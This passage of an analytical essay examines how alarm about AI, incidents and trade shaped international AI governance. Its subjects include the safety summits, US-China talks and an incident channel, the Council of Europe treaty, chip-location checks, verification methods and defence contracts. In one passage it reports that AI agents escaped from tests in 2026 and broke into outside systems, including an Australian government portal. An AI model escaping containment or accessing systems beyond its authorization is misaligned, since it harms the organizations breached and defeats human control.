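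Ministers had already found the money, and alarm had a clearer effect on how they used it. In June Sunak put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an article warning of a race to "God-like AI". By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test frontier models.

The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that February, and it now concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on issues such as bias.

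The British institute receives about £66 million a year, roughly six times the American institute's budget, although Britain has few frontier developers. Officials in both countries heard the same warnings, often from the same people, so the warnings cannot explain the difference. A government without large AI companies may have more to gain from testing other countries' models, because testing gives it access and influence it would otherwise lack.

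### From Seoul to Paris

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. On paper, this is the closest any of the summits came to limiting frontier AI, but each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them, as OpenAI did within a year.

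Governments at the Seoul summit agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. By the time leaders met in Paris in February 2025, their focus had shifted away from severe risk. President Macron's government called the meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to announce more than €100 billion of investment in France. The final statement dealt mostly with inclusive and sustainable AI and did not mention the thresholds. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not.

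The United States and Britain had nearly opposite reasons for not signing the summit's statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety, and warned against heavy regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

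The statement contained little alarm about extinction, so such alarm cannot explain the split. The change of president explains much of the American refusal. Fear of China probably contributed too, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, which Trump called a wake-up call for American industry. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Only the first summit had the word "safety" in its name.

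### Washington and Beijing, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

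The talks produced nothing further, but in Lima on 16 November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own published accounts of the meeting. It was the two countries' first agreement, however informal, to restrict the military use of AI.

The idea of keeping humans in control of nuclear launches came from nuclear policy and predated the AI alarm of 2023. The United States, Britain and France had adopted the rule for their own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. China gave up little by agreeing, since it had announced no plan to let a machine launch its missiles. The wider worry about AI may have made the promise more attractive to both Biden and Xi. But the promise included no way to verify compliance and, coming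 two months before Biden left office, had no obvious follow-up.

Rivalry limited these contacts more than any lack of alarm did. Xi's government had signed the Bletchley warning, and Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety the same week. Even so, officials from the two countries met once in a year, while Washington kept tightening controls on the chips China wanted.

### The September 2026 summit

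In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into the systems of outside organizations, including an Australian government data portal. Calls to slow AI down followed. By 14 September, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi in Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the danger, the Associated Press reported. The Council is one of the most suitable audiences for presenting AI as a security emergency, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

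The summit that week produced two results on AI: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the two governments' accounts otherwise matched closely.

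The Security Council briefing cannot have produced the incident channel. Berkowitz reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on creating one in his talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and the briefing came several days later. The summer's break-ins are a more likely cause, since the channel protects each country from mistaking the other's runaway system for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

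The leaders met because of trade. Trump had announced in November 2025 that Xi would make a state visit the following year, long before any break-in by an AI agent. In Washington they also extended a trade truce by two months, worked on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and confirmed Chinese purchases of American coal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House gave its announcement of the results a title about trade, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

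The AI talks were also part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue on AI took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Bessent led the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade talks, led the Chinese side. Diplomats and national security officials had held the 2024 talks in Geneva.

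This arrangement has an innocent explanation, since Bessent manages the whole relationship with China for Trump. It still matters because neither leader would want a dispute over AI or tariffs to spoil progress on the other. If the truce breaks down, the AI dialogue may end too.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, offered The Straits Times another explanation, saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks on AI. If Chan is right, this fits Aschenbrenner's idea of bargaining from strength better than the hope that shared fear will bring rivals together. But Trump has agreed to very little so far, and he may not be confident enough to accept a limit that would hurt American companies.

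Warnings about human extinction were common in both 2024 and 2026, but they did not lead to regular talks in 2024. By September 2026 there had also been real incidents and a trade truce. Because both were new, nobody can say which made the difference, and both may have been necessary. General alarm alone looks like the weakest of the three explanations, though it seems to help explain why officials in 2026 already had words for what had happened.

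### Whether the incident channel works

There is no public evidence that either government has used the channel or that it is ready for use. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described it on 10 November as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody had explained which incidents would call for its use or what the two governments would tell each other.

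Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff to handle the notifications. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country would likely trigger a notification. Chan, who also spoke to VOA, suggested events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

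Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident through a channel with a rival, since silence might look like hostility, but no reason to report an attack it ordered. The rival would also have to decide whether to believe that a reported accident was one. Triolo added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

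China and the United States also have older channels between their militaries, which held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They met again later that month in Shanghai under a separate agreement on safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These groups have named participants, regular meetings and written rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, none of which the AI channel has yet.

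Even a working hotline can fail when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis carried only messages, and its value depended on both leaders wanting to send them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

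### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The day after the meeting, he spoke on a different subject, telling the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

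These promises differ because a system that picks a target during a battle is making a military decision but may not be launching a major operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has answered that or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

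No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, VOA reported a week later. In Beijing's account, Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). He may have meant this to include weapons, but the Chinese account does not mention military limits. The only public evidence for the agreement is therefore one American official's recollection.

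On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence was easy to sign because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on it in 1985 and the five nuclear powers had repeated it in 2022. A rule for military AI would have needed definitions that no one had negotiated. Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments wrote it down. The 2026 understanding covers far more but commits no one to specific wording.

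Fear of an AI accident is a plausible motive for the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an opponent does. He agreed that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also thought that experts had worked out too few concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or prolonging a war, and wanted that done "before paying a terrible price". Another plausible motive is that the trip had to show results. Bessent presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's Asian tour.

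Trump's remarks on AI regulation that week were mixed. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he called "almost completely good". His administration had tightened its chip controls on China three days before he met Xi.

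### The second dialogue and the G20

The September agreement promised a further exchange on AI in November, which officials were to hold separately from the leaders' discussion of AI in Shenzhen. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the date as 27 November and said that officials were preparing the exchange within the trade negotiations. Neither government seems to have said publicly whether it took place.

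Diplomats can also agree to a dialogue with little content. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, China and Australia set up their own AI dialogue on safety, governance and applications, alongside plans for a tourism year, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Australia had a recent break-in to discuss, so an incident may have prompted this dialogue as well. The chair of APEC's senior officials, a Chinese diplomat, said members had reached "an important consensus" on AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Talks like these keep officials acquainted. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a first conversation about how each side sees the risks was the most realistic short-term goal.

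China would prefer a wider forum. On 28 September a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the new arrangement reflected the American approach, which is limited to safety and early warning, more than China's own. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). At a Security Council debate in November, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and against putting up technological barriers, according to El Balad's *الصين*. Such desecuritization would suit China, since Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds.

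The G20 has not yet produced anything in response to AI alarms. Its leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The American hosts have cut sixteen working groups to four tracks. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI, presented as a field for innovation, as one of three main themes alongside deregulation and abundant energy. People involved in the planning told Patrick (2026) that the summit would mainly provide the setting for another meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). If that meeting happens, it will be their fourth in 2026 and the best chance before the new year to write down what they agreed in Shenzhen.

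### A treaty that began before the alarm

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Britain, the United States, Israel and the European Union signed the treaty that day. China took no part in the negotiations.

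Governments that join the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They have to assess risks, give people who suffer harm a way to complain, report to a conference of the members, and exchange relevant information. They must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but the convention does not require them to impose one, and it sets no binding limit on what anyone may build. It takes effect three months after five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

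The Council of Europe's AI treaty grew out of concerns among the Council's lawyers about discrimination, surveillance and unfair decisions by officials, rather than alarm about AI, incidents or trade. The Council set up its first committee on AI in September 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and finished the treaty in May 2024 after the usual drafts, objections and compromises. The treaty's design was largely settled by the time of the 2023 alarm, which may have helped attract attention and signatures.

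The compromises were large. Governments must apply the convention to their own agencies, but each can choose whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or deal with them by other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. It also excludes research on unreleased systems unless the testing could interfere with people's rights, as it probably would if an agent escaped from a test and broke into a health database.

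The negotiators who avoided emergency politics got a treaty, partly by leaving out the areas where governments invoke emergencies. A member that decided AI was a matter of national survival could move its most powerful systems into a defence programme, and the convention would no longer apply to them. Britain signed the treaty, which exempts national security, in September 2024. But five months later it refused to sign the non-binding Paris statement, partly because it thought the statement did too little to address national security.

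## Verification of AI limits: more demand, less access

A government that thinks a rival's AI could ruin it will want strong proof that the rival has stopped development. But it will be unwilling to let the rival's inspectors into its own laboratories, since whatever they learn might help the rival catch up or attack. Treating AI risk as an emergency can therefore increase the demand for inspection while making governments less willing to allow it. For example, the anthrax letters of 2001 made germ warfare more frightening but did not soften American officials' opposition to an inspection system.

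### Why arms control is rare

Arms are expensive, and two rivals that cut their forces equally would be about as safe as before and richer. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that governments seldom do this because of the need for monitoring. Each side has to see enough of the other's forces to check that the other is keeping the agreement, but the same access may show where those forces are weak and how to destroy them. If a state needs to see more than its rival can safely show, they cannot agree, even if both would like to. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

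Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because it feared they would help the United States find Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

A calculation with invented numbers shows which kinds of fear make the problem worse. Suppose a state values a limit on both sides at 10 and thinks its rival is 20% likely to cheat. It would lose 100 if the cheating went undetected and nothing if inspectors caught it in time. If inspectors catch a share *q* of cheating, the state's expected loss from cheating is 20(1 − *q*). The state must also admit inspectors itself, which would expose secrets worth *C* under full inspection and proportionally less under lighter inspection. It should therefore sign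 only if 20(1 − *q*) + *Cq* is no more than 10. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

| Value of the limit | Cost of undetected cheating | Cost of exposed secrets (*C*) | Cheating that inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 71% |
| 10 | 200 | 6 | 88% |
| 10 | 100 | 12 | No level is enough |
| 15 | 100 | 12 | 63% |

Fear of the rival makes undetected cheating and exposed secrets seem more harmful, so it can rule out an agreement. But fear of the technology makes the limit more valuable, and in the last row this makes an agreement possible again. An alarm that raises both fears could make an agreement more or less likely.

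### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always distinguish the two from a distance. American officials therefore wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work. They never resolved these differences, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on the ground.

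Coe and Vaynman's argument explains why Moscow wanted few visits. Khrushchev had told Kennedy in 1961 that more than three a year would amount to espionage. But the argument doesn't explain very well why the talks failed over the difference between three visits and seven. Inspectors travelling under Soviet escort would hardly have learned much more from four extra trips, and American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites.

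Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that no technical expert had produced either. Khrushchev believed American officials had hinted they would settle for about three, and he was angry when they asked for more. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents thought even seven was too few. The Cuban missile crisis was only months old, so both leaders had a sense of danger. Fear helped them reach a treaty, but only one that each could check with satellites and instruments outside the other's country.

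### What had changed by 1987

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles as inspectors from the other side watched. At first each side could make up to twenty short-notice visits a year to declared sites. American inspectors lived for years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah.

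The biggest change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and had begun to see openness as useful. In 1986 he let American scientists put seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site, and his government accepted on-site inspection of large military exercises in Europe. The secrets at stake had also become less valuable, because satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for more than 25 years. The treaty was easier to check than a numerical limit, since any banned missile that inspectors found after the deadline would be a violation. Both countries also kept thousands of warheads on other missiles, so a little cheating would not have been decisive.

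Alarm explains the nuclear inspections less well than improved relations do. Fear of nuclear war in Europe peaked in 1983, when millions of people protested against new American missiles, and that November the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks. Reagan may have taken the danger more seriously afterwards, but the inspections came only after relations had improved.

The Americans also retreated from their own proposal for a right to visit any suspect site. When Soviet negotiators accepted broad inspections in 1987, American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet visitors. Negotiators settled for declared sites and narrow tests. The Votkinsk factory, for example, still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray part of a missile inside its container. This let them tell the two types apart but not study the design. Inspections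 ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of having built a banned missile.

### A location check that looked like a weapon

The nearest equivalent for AI is a dispute over computer chips. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from diverting advanced American chips to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from that July, lists several ways to check where exported chips are, including audits at the customer's site and certificates from an American company that controls the chips.

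Another option in the draft is a "ping", in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The ping gives only a rough distance and doesn't show what the chip is computing.

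On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, over suspected "back doors" (hidden ways in) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions the American calls for tracking. The regulator also said that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for "remote shutdown" as mature, according to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Nvidia denied having any back doors, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

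The regulator thus treated a proposal to locate chips as evidence that Washington could switch them off, which went beyond the bill. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying that the bill may not be read as requiring a "kill switch". The Action Fund concludes that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause says only that the bill doesn't require them, a difference a wary Chinese official would notice. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. In this campaign it talks of keeping chips from "foreign adversaries", which is national securitization.

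Beijing may have had other motives. The summons came about two weeks after Washington had let H20 sales resume, and China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that in August Chinese authorities urged firms to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work. Either fear of back doors or a wish to protect domestic suppliers would explain that advice. The American location check was also not neutral, because it was meant to enforce a ban against China.

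### Where the chip disputes stand

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that the company had told China the H20 had no back doors, as 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle. The Chinese regulator doesn't appear to have published any finding. The trade has since moved to a stronger chip, the H200, which Trump allowed Nvidia to sell to China in December 2025 in return for a 25% charge. Nvidia sells few H200s in China, partly because the Chinese government has been slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

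The US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). The American semiconductor industry's main association had called its requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who says she has no legal training, points out that the committee's version lets the government choose among several kinds of check. If the government chooses inspections, they need only be periodic, so an owner who knew the date could move the chips.

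In the autumn a scandal gave the Chip Security Act new momentum. *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, to be a Chinese asset with close ties to Huang. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Members of Congress had written the act more than a year before the scandal, and the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included it, but Foster says the scandal won over colleagues. On 3 December Congress was still considering the act, and supporters hoped to pass it as part of the defence bill because Trump would be reluctant to veto the defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

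Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, software that reports which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which each advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to confirm it before going online. Depending on who could withdraw a licence, this might come close to the remote shutdown that Beijing complained about. If the bill became law, Chinese officials would have a better reason to distrust any American device, including one that a future treaty relied on.

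### What inspectors could check

Researchers from China, the United States and Britain have looked for ways around this distrust. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) start by turning broad aims into checkable claims. "We ran no training above this amount of computation" can be checked, unlike the vaguer "We develop AI responsibly". They discuss three approaches, based respectively on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and treat them as complementary. They also say that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements China and the United States could both accept will take more research and testing.

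Four methods come up most often in proposals of this kind.

| Method | What it can show | What it may give away | How to narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much advanced computing power a country has | Where that power is, and so what to attack | Report rough locations and check a random sample |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether a site matches its owner's declaration | Layout, customers and security weaknesses | Visit declared sites only and cover unrelated equipment |
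| On-chip records | How much computation a training run used | Training methods, if the records are detailed | Have the chip prove a total and nothing else |
| Third-party evaluation | What a model can do | Its weaknesses and its developer's methods | Report only whether the model has passed an agreed threshold |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them, but they may have trouble finding the chips to begin with. The Commerce Department cleared a Chinese firm called New Matrix to assemble computers with H200 chips, and reporters found an empty shell at its listed address. If Washington cannot be sure who receives the chips it has licensed, international inspectors would start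 with an unreliable list of where the chips are.

Inspecting data centres would solve part of the problem, since large ones are hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests stationing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question staff and examine the machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets site owners limit what inspectors see. In a challenge inspection, the owner may remove sensitive papers, cover displays, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. Random selection works well for buildings full of identical racks.

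Records made by the chips themselves could replace some visits. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code that would change if the model did. Inspectors would later sample some chips and ask the owner for a training history that produced those fingerprints. To hide a large run, the owner would have to keep many chips out of the sample or invent a training history that matched the fingerprints. But whoever designs the recording component would have to convince the other side that it does nothing else, the same problem as in the H20 dispute.

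Governments will find evaluators the hardest to share, because evaluators learn the most about a model. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese law gives independent evaluators, such as those Anthropic has admitted, no lasting place in a laboratory. Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but under rules that apply to services offered to the public. Each country could use its own evaluators and exchange only a yes-or-no result, but then it would have to trust the other's evaluators. Reports sent through the incident channel would reveal less about a model, but even a short one can contain something sensitive.

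Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. From the 1990s, American and Russian laboratories developed "information barriers", which measure a warhead's radiation and show only a green or red light. Both countries had to be able to examine the machine, since a host might rig it to show green and an inspector might hide a recorder inside. The obvious answer is to design such tools jointly. Shih and colleagues discuss how to develop verification tools that both sides would trust, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that verification research may be one of the safer subjects for rivals to share. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up this research and also to extend its lead over China. Both recommendations are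 defensible, but a Chinese engineer might wonder which goal an American verification chip was meant to serve. An account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has already voiced a similar suspicion, warning before the September summit that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

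Katzke and Futerman think Coe and Vaynman's problem is much less severe for superintelligence than for AI in general. They borrow two tests from a later article by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Inspection is easier when outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Ordinary AI does badly on both tests, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would fail. But a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on a system that nobody has built. If a country kept its military AI at other sites, inspecting those data centres would reveal little about it.

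They also think that inspection could work even if it were far from perfect. In their game, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back while the other races. (Their printed table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended payoffs clear.) If a state puts the chance that its rival will hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it should hold back if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

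Another of their examples is far less encouraging. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. Inspection would have to bring the 20% below 10% to change that decision, so the United States would need to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. The two answers differ because being left behind is only slightly worse than a race in the game, but as bad as extinction in the example. Katzke and Futerman are right that the required confidence is always short of certainty, but a government that has come to see a Chinese victory as the end of the nation will want something close to it.

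A project might also stand out less than Katzke and Futerman expect. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing, and a company's next product would be harder to recognize than the kind of state project they have in mind. Inspectors could still apply a limit on computation without knowing anyone's intentions, but the limit would also cover ordinary commercial models, which would give companies more reason to fight it.

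Size may also become a worse guide to which AI work is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computation, and Scher and colleagues make a similar concession about new methods. If AI systems take over AI research, the dangerous advance might come from thousands of small experiments. Inspectors would then have to read the research itself, which companies and governments most want to keep secret. AI could help inspectors search the records, but Daley warns that better analysis also lets them work out things they were never supposed to learn. Better detection can therefore make the inspected side less willing to hand over its records.

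Daley considers a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation. Chips and data centres would produce records that are hard to falsify, and a jointly run office would compare them with chip inventories. Inspectors would ask for limited access only if the two did not match. Both countries could keep building AI, and each would have some warning of what the other was doing. Other countries that host large numbers of chips would also have to take part.

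Such an arrangement requires less of both governments than a cap does, but each must still value warning of its rival's progress more than the chance to surprise its rival. Daley thinks this is plausible as long as neither expects a small lead to last. If the leading government believes that the first superintelligence would give its owner a permanent advantage, it has no reason to tell its rival how close it is to building one.

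## Frontier AI developers and defence establishments

Foreign inspectors would have more trouble getting into an AI laboratory that also worked for the armed forces. In 2018 Google decided to leave a Pentagon drone project after its staff protested. By July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all had Pentagon contracts. Talk of a contest with China may have led the companies to take these contracts, or the Pentagon's demand and money may have been enough.

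| Date | Step | Reason given | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google decides to leave Project Maven | It would not design AI for weapons | Keeping researchers who objected |
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its ban on military use | Some national security work fits its mission | Access to government customers |
| October 2024 | President Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI | The United States could lose its lead by adopting AI too slowly | For companies, a keen buyer and help with data centres |
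| July 2025 | The Pentagon completes awards to four developers | Keeping an advantage over adversaries | Up to $200 million each, and a way into government sales |
| February 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and mass surveillance is undemocratic | Its standing with staff and customers |
| October 2026 | President Trump names the head of a new Super Intelligence Force | Not being first would be risky | For companies, a promise of light regulation |

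### From Project Maven to the 2024 memorandum

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's part in "the business of war", and some resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Beijing had announced its plan to lead the world in AI a year earlier, so Google could already have cited competition with China as a reason to stay. Losing researchers, who were in high demand, was apparently a greater risk to Google than losing one contract.

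In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but still prohibited people from using its tools to develop weapons or cause harm. A spokesperson said some national security uses fitted the company's mission, such as its work with a Pentagon research agency on making open-source software more secure. Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" five months later and Biden signed his memorandum nine months later, so neither can have caused the change.

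Biden's memorandum ordered agencies to adopt frontier AI faster, and officials promised to protect AI companies from spies and help them build data centres. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that the United States could have the best AI and still fall behind a rival that put its own to use sooner. Within six weeks, Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic had joined Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to similar customers. OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a defence start-up, on "national security missions" (quoted in Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract*, 2025).

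The timing suggests that the memorandum helped, but companies usually negotiate such deals for months, and Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for some intelligence work that June. Meta also had its own reason, since Reuters had reported three days before its announcement that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama.

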